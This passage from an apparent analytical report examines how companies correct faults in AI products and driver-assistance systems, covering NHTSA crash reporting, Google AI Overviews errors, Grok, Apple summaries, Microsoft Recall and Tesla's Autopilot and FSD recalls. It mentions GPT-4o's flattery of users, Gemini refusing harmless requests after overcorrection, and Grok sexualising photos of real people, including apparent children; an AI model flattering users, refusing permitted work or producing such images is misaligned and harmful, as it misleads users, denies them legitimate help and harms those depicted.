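The lack of mileage data matters less when several reports describe the same failure, such as cars hitting stationary vehicles. But if reports rise by a third after a software update, it is hard to tell without mileage data whether the update made the cars more dangerous or owners are simply using the feature more.

The published data also omit details that would help outsiders connect a crash with an update. A company can ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the automation feature, whether the car was operating within its intended conditions, and the written account of the crash. NHTSA still receives this information, but independent researchers may not be able to tell which version was in use or what the car did. The senators' letter describes Tesla as the only company that regularly withholds such details.

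### What NHTSA decided in 2026

NHTSA considered these objections in 2026 and left the order unchanged. In May, it asked for approval to keep collecting the reports for three more years (*Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget*, 2026). It kept the 30-second window to allow for the time it takes to hand over control and for drivers who are confused about whether the system is on. It declined to require mileage, describing the order as an "early-warning mechanism" rather than a way to compare companies, and added that it can ask for mileage during an investigation.

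That answer is reasonable for an obvious defect, but a company whose crash rate is too high but shows no striking pattern may never be investigated. The NTSB recommended mileage reporting in 2017. In 2026 it closed that recommendation, classifying NHTSA's response as unacceptable, and its replacement recommendations do not mention mileage. The senators asked NHTSA in June to require mileage reporting.

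NHTSA had made the more substantial changes in June 2025, when it narrowed which crashes must be reported and dropped its one-day deadline for some reports. Consumer Reports objected that the new version of the order removed some reporting and did little about crashes that companies fail to report. NHTSA also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. In *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*, the law firm Honigman expected a proposal before the order was due to expire in April 2026, but in May the agency was still planning one.

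NHTSA also declined to require reports of near misses, because of the extra work for companies. The order defines a crash as a physical impact, so companies don't have to report a driverless car that blocks an ambulance without touching anything. The agency can still learn of such events from complaints and the press. In July 2026 its head said there was a "clear pattern" of self-driving cars interfering with emergency vehicles and that companies must address it quickly, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026).

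NHTSA can open an investigation when it judges a pattern serious enough. It did so in September 2026 with openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software, after five crashes into stopped vehicles. The crashes had killed three people and injured 11 (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*).

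## How faults are corrected, and why corrections fail

A company often corrects the same fault several times, quickly at first and more thoroughly later. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o's flattery, but its corrections could not change the conversations users had already had.

The harm a feature does depends on how much it is used and how often a use causes harm. Some corrections reduce the number of people exposed to the fault, and others change the product so that the fault occurs less often.

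### What each correction changes

Switching a feature off is usually the fastest correction. In an online service, staff can change a setting on the company's servers to remove a button or stop the service answering certain requests, sometimes within minutes. This doesn't change the model. When Google removed the "create image" button from Google Earth in July 2026, it closed one route to its image generator, Nano Banana 2.

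A rollback sends users' requests to an earlier version that the company has kept. The GPT-4o rollback took about a day. A rollback also brings back any faults that the withdrawn update had fixed, and it doesn't fix faults that both versions share.

A company can rewrite a system prompt in hours, but this doesn't change the model's weights. The tendency behind the fault remains, and the new prompt has to counteract it in every conversation. Business customers who build products on the same model usually write their own system prompts, so a correction to the prompt for the company's chatbot may not reach them.

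A filter is a separate program that checks a request before the model receives it, or an answer before the user sees it. A list of blocked terms can go live the same day, but a classifier may take weeks to train and test. The model can still produce the harmful answer whenever the filter fails to recognise it. For AI agents, Qi and colleagues put input filters where the agent takes in information and permission gates where it acts. A check on the agent's final reply comes too late if the agent has already sent an email. Qi and colleagues also warn that extra safeguards can make a system less useful or more expensive.

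A company can also restrict a feature to certain users, countries or subjects. This often takes only a settings change, though an age limit requires a way to determine users' ages. The feature works as before for every use that is still allowed. Restrictions also do little to protect bystanders, such as a person whose photograph a permitted user uploads.

Retraining changes the model's weights and can weaken the tendency that causes the fault. It takes weeks or months, including testing. Because retraining can disturb other behaviour, the company has to validate the new model rather than rely only on its evidence about the old one. Retraining also doesn't change copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

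### Fixing the examples instead of the fault

Google began showing AI Overviews to everyone in the United States on 14 May 2024, and the answers about rocks and glue spread within days. By the end of the month, the company had made more than a dozen technical changes (SiliconANGLE, 2024). These included measures against nonsense, satire and user-written material, and limits on which subjects could trigger an overview. Google stressed that it looked for changes that would also help with queries it had never seen, rather than just fixing queries one by one.

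A company that works through reported cases makes quick progress at first, then much slower progress once journalists have run out of striking examples. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 10,000 different searches can trigger the same fault. The second most common search is half as frequent as the most common, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. Blocking the 100 most common searches removes 53% of the errors. Blocking 200 removes 60%, and removing 90% means blocking almost 3,800.

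Google made at least one correction of this narrow kind in January 2026, when it removed its AI overviews for two searches about the normal range of liver tests. The Guardian had found the overviews misleading. They listed many numbers with little context and did not account for the patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality, and some experts feared that people with liver disease might delay follow-up care. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* confirmed that both overviews were gone. Google said its clinicians had found that in many instances the information was not inaccurate, and that it makes broad improvements where overviews lack context. Removing two overviews would not, by itself, help a patient who asked about kidney tests. Google had also announced extra protections for health searches in May 2024, but these did not prevent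 the misleading liver test overviews.

The fix for satire and user-written material has also had gaps. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of a New York Times report, describes a journalist who wrote on his own website that he had won an imaginary hot-dog-eating contest. A day later, an AI Overview listed him first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists. Google replied that most such examples are searches people wouldn't actually make. That is probably true of this search, as it was of the one about eating rocks, but the same weakness could affect a search for a reputable surgeon.

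*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) is the most detailed check of the current product. The researchers entered 55,393 trending US searches from 13 March to 21 April 2026 and collected the 7,583 overviews that appeared. A language model split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each with the pages that Google cited. The cited pages supported 89.0% of the claims and contradicted 2.7%. The pages disagreed with each other on another 1.4%, and the researchers found no support for the remaining 7.0% in the text they could retrieve. One overview described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, but its sources described a flight around the Moon without entering orbit.

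These figures measure whether an overview matches its sources, which may themselves be wrong. The researchers also left out social media pages, so some claims counted as unsupported may have been supported there. The automated checking seems sound. Two people rechecked 100 of its verdicts and agreed with 98, and the other two were mistakes in Google's favour.

In the study, the sites cited in Google's overviews were more credible on average than the other results on the first page, scoring 0.73 against 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the quality of the sources had little to do with whether the overview reported them correctly. Better sources would therefore not have prevented one error described in the New York Times report. Google linked to the Classical Music Hall of Fame's list of members, which includes Yo-Yo Ma, but told the user there was no record of his induction.

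Limiting overviews on certain subjects reduces exposure to them but does not necessarily make the remaining overviews more accurate. Overviews appeared on 7.5% of searches about politics and 26.6% of those about health, but subjects with few overviews did not reliably have fewer unsupported claims.

Other faults fall outside the 2024 repairs. In September 2026, Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam reported new research finding that Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories. A filter for nonsense or satire is unlikely to catch a conspiracy theory that its believers discuss seriously.

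### Fixes that cause new faults

Google's Gemini chatbot is an example of overcorrection. Image generators had tended to repeat stereotypes, for example by showing most doctors as white men, so Google tuned Gemini to show a wider range of people. In February 2024, users found that it also did this for German soldiers of the Second World War. Google acknowledged that it had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong, and that the model had also become too cautious and refused harmless requests. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people and began restoring the ability only in late August, although Creative Bloq calls the suspension brief.

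Replacing a model can make answers more accurate but harder to check. Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, tested Google Search in October 2025 and again in February 2026 with questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions written by OpenAI. Between the two rounds, Google replaced Gemini 2 with Gemini 3 as the model behind AI Overviews. The share of correct answers rose from 85% to 91%, but among the correct answers, the share that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%. By these figures, the share of overviews that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to 40%.

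Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't reflect what people search for. Errors in the answer key would have affected both rounds, so they don't easily explain the change between them. Oumi's method probably exaggerates how many claims lack support. Oumi compared overviews only with the passages that Google's links pointed to and found support for 67% of claims, whereas Xu and colleagues read whole pages and found support for 89%. The two studies also used different searches, so the difference in method may not account for the whole gap.

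The New York Times reported that these error rates amount to tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. That figure assumes that an overview appears on every one of Google's 5 trillion searches a year. If overviews appear on only 13.7% of searches, as in the study of trending searches, the total is about 7 million an hour. Ordinary searches are also probably easier than SimpleQA's questions, which would lower the total further. But more than 2 billion people now encounter the overviews, so even a small error rate produces many errors. Neither study measured the overviews of May 2024, so neither can be used to judge how much Google's first repairs achieved.

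### Users whom the correction misses

Apple's news summaries ran on users' own phones, which made them harder to withdraw than a web feature. The feature produced the false alert about Luigi Mangione and another falsely stating that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had been arrested. Apple switched the news summaries off with iOS 18.3, which it released to the public on 27 January 2025, about six weeks after the BBC complained. People who didn't install the update kept the feature. The update also left AI summaries of messages and emails in place. Errors in these can also mislead users, but there is no publisher to complain about them.

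Apple's feature ran only on its newer iPhones, so it reached far fewer people than AI Overviews. Apple added italics and a warning when it restored the summaries, which help readers doubt a false headline but don't make one less likely. 9to5Mac's later impression that the summaries had improved is encouraging, though a count of false headlines before and after would be much better evidence.

Users may also reverse a correction. OpenAI's GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o, but after users protested at losing the older model, the company soon let subscribers choose it again. The people most attached to GPT-4o were presumably the most likely to switch back. If it was harming some of them, an average over all users would overstate how much harm the new model had removed.

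### Harm that has already spread

In late December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI made it easy for users of his social network, X, to edit any posted photograph with its chatbot, Grok. Many users had Grok sexualise pictures of real women, and some did the same with pictures of children. In August, a reporter at The Verge had already found that a related Grok tool made sexualised videos of a celebrity.

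The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. At that rate, each day of delay added about 270,000 images. On 9 January 2026, X restricted image generation in Grok's replies to paying subscribers. This reduced the number of people who could make such images, but it did not protect the people shown in them or cover Grok's separate app. Some days later, X said it had blocked all users, including subscribers, from editing images to put real people in revealing clothing.

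Reuters reporters then tested Grok with photographs of themselves and colleagues. It still produced sexualised images in most of their attempts, even when they said the person had not consented. The correction X had announced was therefore at best partial. The British regulator Ofcom and the European Commission opened investigations that January. Even a perfect block on new images would have left the existing ones in circulation, because people could already have saved and reposted them.

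The fault was also easy to foresee, and finding it did not require wide use. A few testers could have found it in an afternoon with photographs of consenting colleagues, as the reporters did afterwards.

Google was much quicker to roll back the "create image" button in Google Earth, which it introduced on 30 July 2026. Users could zoom in on a place and generate a picture from Google's satellite, aerial and 3D data. Google suggested using the tool to visualise history or plan property developments. Researchers immediately warned that it would help people fake satellite photographs (The Straits Times, *‘Irresponsible’: Google rolls back new satellite image AI tool after backlash*, 2026). On 31 July, AFP journalists used it to fabricate scenes including an explosion in Paris and a nuclear site in Iran.

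Google first pointed to its rules against misinformation and to the invisible watermark in each picture. Later that day it removed the image generation button and promised stronger guardrails. *Google Earth slams the brakes on Gemini image generation* (Schenck, 2026) reports that Google also said the pictures had never appeared in Google Earth for other people to see. This limited the harm within Google Earth, but elsewhere an invisible watermark helps only people who think to check for it. Google had already seen users sharing screenshots that appeared to break its rules.

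Similar fakes had done damage before. An AI-generated image of an explosion at the Pentagon briefly unsettled markets in 2023, and a satellite image altered to show a destroyed US base drew millions of views early in the US war with Iran. Google could have run AFP's test before launch. Its public statements don't describe its testing, so it may have done so and judged the watermark sufficient.

On 7 July, Meta launched Muse Image, an image generator in its Meta AI chatbot. One option let people base a picture on any public Instagram account by mentioning it. Meta had included public profiles automatically, and it removed the option after three days (Calabrese, 2026, *Meta removes controversial Instagram AI photo feature after social media backlash*). SAG-AFTRA, the US actors' union, had urged its members to opt out and objected that the default placed an unfair burden on users (The Express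 Tribune, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA urges members to opt out as Meta faces backlash*). The talent agency CAA also protested (Lindsay, 2026, *Meta Removes Muse AI Instagram Feature After Backlash*).

In a statement quoted in AdNews' *Meta muzzles Muse* (2026), Meta said it had meant to give people control over their public content but had "missed the mark". It discontinued only the option to pull from Instagram accounts. Muse Image can still take photos as input, according to The Straits Times' *Meta scraps AI image feature amid privacy backlash* (2026).

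The feature worked as Meta had designed it, so no amount of accuracy testing would have found a fault. Engineers would call this a failure of validation, because Meta had built the wrong product for the people whose photographs it used. Asking a few hundred Instagram users whether they wanted to be included would probably have revealed the problem.

### A correction before general release

Microsoft's Recall, a search feature for Windows, is the only product in this group that its maker corrected before most people could use it. Microsoft announced it on 20 May 2024 and planned to ship it on new computers on 18 June. Recall takes a picture of the screen every few seconds so that users can search for anything they have seen. Security researchers who examined early versions found that it stored text from these pictures in an unencrypted database that malicious software could read.

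On 7 June, Microsoft said that Recall would be off unless the user turned it on, and that users would have to prove their identity to open it. Less than a week later it postponed the launch. By September it had redesigned the storage to include encryption and added a way to remove the feature completely. Volunteers in its Windows testing programme got a preview in November, and general release began in April 2025, ten months late.

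Delaying Recall let Microsoft change its architecture, which would have been harder once millions of computers held databases in the old format. But when Tom's Hardware tried the preview in December 2024, the filter meant to stop Recall from saving card numbers and similar details missed some of them. Even so, a thief would now have had to defeat the encryption to read those details, which the original design did not require.

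Outsiders found the feature's main weakness before its general release. They could do this because the feature ran on the user's own computer, where researchers could inspect its files. They can't examine a chatbot this way when it runs on a company's servers.

### How a vehicle recall works

In the examples so far, each company decided for itself whether it had a fault, how to correct it and when it had finished. US law gives carmakers less freedom. A manufacturer that decides its vehicles have a safety defect must tell NHTSA within five working days, notify owners and provide a free remedy. The same rules apply to software defects, which the manufacturer may fix with an over-the-air update. Such a fix is still called a recall, although owners don't have to return their cars.

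Manufacturers start most recalls themselves. Where they don't, NHTSA's investigators look for patterns in owners' complaints, crash reports and other data. If they find one, they may open a preliminary evaluation, which usually takes months. They ask the manufacturer for its records of crashes, complaints and design changes, and judge whether there may be a defect. They can then close the case or move to an engineering analysis, which is more detailed and can take a year or more. It may include vehicle tests, inspections and comparisons with similar models.

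If the analysis points to a safety defect, NHTSA can ask the manufacturer for a recall. A manufacturer that refuses can argue its case at a public meeting. The agency can then order the recall and, if necessary, defend the order in court. Most manufacturers agree well before that. The cars usually stay on the road with the suspected defect throughout this process.

Manufacturers can issue a remedy without NHTSA's prior approval. If crashes continue in repaired vehicles, or complaints suggest that the repair doesn't work, the agency can open a recall query. It asks how the manufacturer chose and tested the remedy, compares vehicles before and after the repair, and may press for another recall. In April 2024 it opened a query into Tesla's Autopilot remedy, part of which drivers could reverse. A manufacturer may also have to address similar faults again on its own initiative, as Waymo has with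 its driverless taxis.

### Vehicles updated and harm removed

Over-the-air updates can reach nearly every car within weeks, whereas many owners never take a recalled car to a garage. Manufacturers report how many vehicles they have repaired, and a figure of 99% sounds like a problem solved. But it measures delivery. The share of future crashes that a remedy prevents is

share of driving done in repaired cars × share of those crashes that the remedy prevents in a repaired car

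With invented figures, a weak update can do less good than a slow repair:

| Remedy | Driving done in repaired cars | Crashes prevented in those cars | Future crashes prevented overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-the-air update that adds a warning | 99% | 30% | 30% |
| Garage repair of the faulty part | 70% | 95% | 67% |

A remedy can't prevent the crashes that happen before it is introduced. If the cars stay in use for ten years, the investigation takes two, and the crash rate is steady, a perfect repair to every car prevents only 80% of all the crashes. The weak update prevents 24%.

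A remedy's effect on the cars that receive it is the hardest of these quantities to measure. Suppose a defect caused ten crashes a year, and the manufacturer updated every car at once. By the rule of three, about 16 weeks without a crash would show with 95% confidence that the crash rate had fallen. To show that it had fallen by at least 90%, NHTSA would need three years without a crash. The crash count would also fall if owners drove less or used the feature less after the update, even if the software were no better, which is another reason for investigators to ask for mileage.

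## Driver assistance sold to the public and changed by update

Tesla has sold driver assistance since 2015 and changes it by over-the-air update in cars already on the road. Its older system, Autopilot, combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which holds a speed and a distance from the car in front, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Tesla intended Autosteer mainly for motorways. Full Self-Driving (FSD) also makes turns, responds to traffic lights and drives on city streets. Both are Level 2 systems, which the driver must supervise at all times.

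### Customers as supervisors

In October 2015, Tesla switched on Autosteer through a software update to cars that people already owned. It released FSD in stages, first as a beta for a small group of customers in October 2020, then to owners whose cars had recorded careful driving, and in November 2022 to everyone in North America who had bought it. In 2024 the company replaced "beta" in the name with "(Supervised)". Starting with careful drivers limited the harm in the early stages, but it also made the trial a poor guide to what would happen when everyone else used the system.

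The cars send video and other data to Tesla. Staff label road markings and other features in the video, engineers use it to train the software, and owners receive a new version. Electrek reported that in January 2026 Elon Musk said Tesla needed about 10 billion miles of driving data to reach safe unsupervised driving, after earlier suggesting 6 billion. Owners had passed 12 billion miles by July. The target, like his old billion-mile definition of "beta", included no limit on crashes.

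Updates also make the driver's job harder. A driver learns from experience which junctions the car handles badly, and a new version can suddenly make some of that knowledge wrong.

### Why supervision is a weak safeguard

If every dangerous error that the driver misses leads to a crash, then

crashes per mile = dangerous errors per mile × chance that the driver misses one

An update that reduces software errors makes driving safer only if the share of errors that drivers miss rises by a smaller factor. Suppose the software makes a dangerous error every 100 miles and the driver misses 1% of them, so the car crashes once every 10,000 miles. An update then cuts the errors to one every 1,000 miles, but the driver, who now rarely has to step in, becomes less attentive and misses 10%. The car still crashes once every 10,000 miles.

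In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues had volunteers on a test track supervise a car that steered and braked almost perfectly for half an hour. The vehicle in front then moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag, which the automation did not avoid. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, and some drivers had been told explicitly about the system's limits. Even so, 21 of 76 hit the object while looking at it, apparently because they expected the car to avoid it. A monitor that checks only hands and eyes would not have flagged these drivers.

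The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by US insurers, studied 14 people who were new to Autopilot. They drove about 12,000 miles with it and received nearly 4,000 attention warnings, usually responding within about three seconds by nudging the wheel. Over time they learned how to stop the warnings from escalating, which does not mean they paid more attention. In 2024 the institute also compared crash records and insurance claims for Nissan and BMW cars with and without partial automation. It found no convincing evidence that the automation prevented crashes. This result does not apply directly to FSD, which does far more than those systems, but it is a reason not to assume that a car is safer because software does some of the driving.

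NHTSA has the most direct evidence on Tesla's own drivers. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers crashes in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit something in its path. In 109 of them, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have had to see the hazard:

| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
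| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In 135 incidents, NHTSA could also see what the driver did. In 82% of them, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. These drivers had satisfied Tesla's attention checks at the time, which shows that someone could pass the checks without supervising the car. The sample includes only crashes, so it can't be used to estimate how often other drivers noticed a hazard and avoided a crash.

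The design of Autopilot made this more likely. NHTSA compared it with other makers' Level 2 systems and called Tesla "an industry outlier" for combining weak attention checks with software that would drive in many conditions. When a driver adjusted the steering by hand, Autopilot resisted and then switched Autosteer off. The other systems NHTSA tested paused their lane centring and resumed it afterwards, so a driver could help steer without losing the feature.

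Tesla says the driver is responsible. It has told regulators and courts that it repeatedly warns drivers to be ready to intervene at all times, according to Newsday. But NHTSA holds that a system can be defective even if the driver misused it, particularly when the design made the misuse foreseeable, as IoT World Today's *NHTSA Escalates Investigation into Tesla's Autopilot* (2022) explains.

### The Autopilot recall of December 2023

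The danger was publicly known long before the recall. In 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove under a lorry crossing its path in Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. NHTSA closed its investigation without seeking a recall, though it criticised Tesla's marketing. According to AgriNews (2023), Tesla's cars used a sensor to detect hands on the steering wheel, and some drivers found it easy to fool.

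NHTSA opened another investigation in August 2021, after 11 incidents in which Teslas on Autopilot had crashed at scenes with stationary emergency vehicles. It reviewed 956 crashes and set aside 489, mostly because the data were too thin, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not on. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sorts the remaining 467 into three groups. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver could have avoided or hit less hard. In 145, the car left the road on a slippery surface, and in 111, the driver had switched off Autosteer by accident. Foreseeable misuse appeared to have played a part in at least 13 fatal crashes.

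After two months of meetings with the agency, Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 US cars with Autopilot on 12 December 2023. It did not accept NHTSA's analysis, and said it was acting to resolve the investigation. The remedy was an update with five parts, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists:

| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| Drivers do not realise that Autosteer has switched off | An optional setting under which cruise control switches off too, so that the car slows noticeably |
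| Drivers use Autopilot away from motorways | Stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs |
| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot is on | Closer monitoring in the first moments |
| Drivers repeatedly ignore warnings | A one-week suspension from Autopilot |
| Warnings are small and low on the screen | Larger text, placed higher, in the Model 3 and Model Y |

Only the first of these dealt directly with the 111 crashes that followed an accidental switch-off, and it was off by default in cars already on the road, so owners had to find it in a menu. NHTSA's testers could turn it on and off while driving. They also covered the cabin camera, compared cars with and without the update, and found no difference in when the warnings began. Tesla later changed the sensitivity of the closer monitoring. It also issued separate updates to reduce crashes on wet roads and in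 turning lanes. It did not include these in the recall, although NHTSA had raised both problems beforehand.

By late April 2024, NHTSA had identified 20 crashes in cars that already had the remedy. Nine were frontal collisions, six happened on slippery roads and five followed an accidental switch-off, so every type of crash in the original investigation had recurred. These crashes were one reason the agency opened its recall query that month.

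Those 20 crashes show that the update did not eliminate the defect, though it may have reduced it. In the year to August 2023, NHTSA counted 216 crashes of the same three types, or about 17 a month. The 20 later crashes occurred over four and a half months, or four to five a month. That looks like a large improvement, but the second count was preliminary, crash reports can arrive late, and cars received the update at different times. A proper comparison needs the mileage driven on Autopilot with and without the update, which NHTSA asked Tesla to provide for each week.

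The query still appears to be open. In August 2024 NHTSA (2024) gave Tesla until the end of that month to finish one of its answers, and the agency does not seem to have published a decision since. By the end of 2025 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), but nobody outside Tesla can say what effect the remedy has had.

### FSD in glare, fog and dust

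In mid-2021 Tesla began dropping radar from its cars and relying on cameras alone. Low sun, fog or dust can blind a camera, so the company added software to detect when the view had deteriorated and warn the driver. NHTSA is investigating whether this software works.

On 28 November 2023, a Tesla using FSD was in a fatal crash in poor visibility. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began to develop an update to the detection software the next day, seven months after the crash. The dates suggest that preparing the report prompted the fix, though NHTSA doesn't say so. It is unclear from the dates when Tesla learned of the crash, so the delay could reflect either a failure of its monitoring or a slow response to a crash it already knew about.

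NHTSA opened its investigation that October, after four such crashes, and later counted nine. Tesla analysed the nine and told the agency that the update might have affected three of them if the cars had had it (NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026)). By the company's own account, then, the update would have made no difference in the other six, and it might not have prevented even those three. Three out of nine is statistically compatible with a true share anywhere between about 7% and 70%, but Tesla had little reason to understate the effect of its own fix.

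On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering 3,203,754 vehicles. NHTSA has doubts about the detection software both in its original form and after the update. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software either missed the problem or warned the driver only just before impact. Tesla's records revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. When it upgraded the case, the agency did not know when Tesla had sent out the update or which cars had it, and it was looking into six more recent incidents. Tesla also said limits in its data had kept it from identifying every crash with FSD on, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting.

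Supervision is a particularly poor safeguard here because a driver squinting into the sun may be unable to tell that the glare impairs the cameras more than it impairs human eyes. NHTSA observed that drivers in the first four crashes may not have known that they were responsible for deciding whether conditions were suitable for FSD.

Tesla could have found this hazard without wide use, which rules out one of the four situations described at the start of the report. NHTSA calls the conditions common. A test driver can find low sun on most clear evenings, and engineers can stage a stationary car in artificial fog as often as they like. Tesla has not made enough public to show whether it ran no such test, ran a poor one or accepted a bad result.

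### Red lights and wrong lanes

In October 2025 NHTSA opened another investigation into FSD, covering about 2.9 million vehicles, because some had driven through red lights or into lanes of oncoming traffic. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) counts 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Some cars had stopped completely at a red light and then driven on before it changed.

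Even an attentive driver has little chance of preventing that kind of error, because a car that has stopped correctly gives no sign that it is about to go wrong. Some complainants reported no warning. The agency is therefore asking whether FSD sometimes acts too suddenly for anyone to supervise it, a more basic question than whether drivers were paying attention.

Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since acted to fix the problem there. Like Google's removal of two overviews about liver tests, this fix leaves the general fault in place unless it also changes how FSD reads traffic signals elsewhere.

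By December 2025 NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports that might be relevant. Its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asked Tesla for details of every case, and for the miles driven with FSD on and off. Tesla asked for more time, explaining in January that it still had 8,313 records to read by hand, at about 300 a day, and could then analyse about ten incidents a week (NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026)). After several extensions to the original deadline of 19 January, NHTSA gave Tesla until 17 April to complete its timelines of the crashes. The agency does not appear to have announced a finding or a recall since then, and the case seems to still be at the preliminary stage. Owners drove nearly 4 billion more miles with FSD between early 2026 and July.

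### A remote-driving feature with less at stake

Tesla's corrections look much better for Actually Smart Summon, which lets an owner call the car across a car park with a phone. NHTSA opened an investigation in January 2025 after several crashes. Tesla released its first fix on 15 January, less than two weeks later, and the last of six on 20 November, according to EVwire's *NHTSA closes Tesla Actually Smart Summon (ASS) investigation*. The updates made the car better at detecting obstacles, moving gates, and snow or condensation blocking a camera.

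NHTSA closed its investigation of Tesla's Smart Summon feature in April 2026 without a recall. Electrek's *NHTSA closes Tesla Smart Summon probe after 159 incidents* reports that 97 of the 159 incidents were crashes, out of millions of sessions. If "millions" means at least two million, that is fewer than one known crash per 20,000 sessions. Nobody was hurt, no air bags deployed and no vehicles needed towing, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). NHTSA said that closing the investigation did not mean it had concluded that no defect existed (Q101.9 FM's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's Actually Smart Summon feature* (2026)).

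The cars mostly hit parked vehicles, garage doors and gates. These were obvious obstacles to test for, so Tesla could probably have found the faults before launch. Because the cars moved at walking pace, Tesla could learn from these crashes with little damage beyond scratched paint, but the same policy of releasing first and patching later may have led to deaths when cars drove in fog.

### The ruling on Tesla's marketing

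A product's name affects how closely people supervise it. NHTSA's Autopilot analysis noted that rival makers generally use words like "assist" or "team", whereas "Autopilot" suggests that the driver is not in control. In December 2025 a California judge ruled that Tesla had marketed Autopilot deceptively, as the letter from the Office of Senator Markey notes. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles had brought the case over the names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days, but the department delayed the suspension to give the company time to correct its marketing.

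The ruling concerned what Tesla told buyers, not how well the software drives, and it does not establish that the names caused any particular crash. It does weaken the argument that Tesla told drivers plainly what they were buying, because the name on the order form conflicted with the company's warnings.

### Tesla's safety figures

Tesla argues that its systems already save lives. Its figures for early 2026 list 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles driven with FSD on in the United States and Canada, or one every 5.3 million miles, compared with one every 660,000 miles for the average US driver (Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*). By those figures, FSD is eight times as safe. Tesla's chief financial officer has reportedly said it is ten times as safe.

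The dispute is over whether the two rates in this comparison measure the same thing. Random variation is a minor concern, because with 830 collisions it would move the FSD rate by only about 7% either way. The 4.4 billion miles are on the scale that Kalra and Paddock thought no developer could reach before release.

The Office of Senator Markey, drawing on a Reuters investigation, objects that Tesla compared crashes in its own cars in which an air bag opened with federal figures for crashes in which a vehicle needed towing. Many crashes that require towing are milder than those that open an air bag, so the comparison makes ordinary drivers look worse. Tesla has a practical reason to count air bag crashes in its own fleet, because an air bag opening triggers an automatic report. That doesn't justify using a different measure for everyone else, since federal data on air bag crashes were available.

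The cars differ too. Koopman, the engineer who led the work on UL 4600, points out in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that Tesla acknowledges the average US car is more than 12 years old. Newer cars from any maker have automatic emergency braking and other equipment that prevents crashes. Koopman dismisses Tesla's whole document as "marketing puffery".

Crash comparisons also depend on the type of road. Tesla reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot and one per 993,000 without it in the third quarter of 2025, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Self Assessment*. Both groups drove Teslas, which accounts for the age of the cars, but people use Autopilot mostly on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. In a hypothetical example, cars might crash once per 2 million miles on motorways and once per 500,000 elsewhere, with or without Autopilot. If motorways made up 90% of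 Autopilot miles and 30% of manual ones, Autopilot would still look 2.4 times as safe. Tesla has partly addressed this problem for FSD by publishing a separate comparison for non-motorway driving, in which it claims five times fewer collisions.

Critics also object to Tesla's five-second window, which is much shorter than NHTSA's 30 seconds. Tesla presents its rule as cautious because it includes some crashes that happen after the driver has taken over. A 30-second window would include more crashes unrelated to the software, such as one at the end of a slip road after the driver has left the motorway. In NHTSA's Autopilot data, 43 of the 55 crashes that followed an accidental switch-off happened within five seconds, so Tesla's rule might miss about a fifth of crashes of that type.

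Missing crash data could matter more. Tesla concedes in its safety report that its cars may fail to report some crashes, and NHTSA found crashes on Autopilot that the cars had never reported to Tesla. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit into why Tesla had filed some crash reports late (NHTSA, 2025). Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. Tesla probably still counts its crashes more fully than most makers do, but comparing an incomplete count with a national total makes FSD look safer than it is.

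These objections can add up. In the table below, only the first row comes from Tesla, and the size of each correction is invented:

| Correction | Average driver: miles per crash | FSD: miles per crash | FSD looks safer by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 660,000 | 5.3 million | 8.0 |
| Half of the average driver's crashes did not open an air bag | 1.32 million | 5.3 million | 4.0 |
| A car as new as a Tesla would have 40% fewer crashes | 2.2 million | 5.3 million | 2.4 |
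| Tesla counts only 80% of FSD crashes | 2.2 million | 4.2 million | 1.9 |

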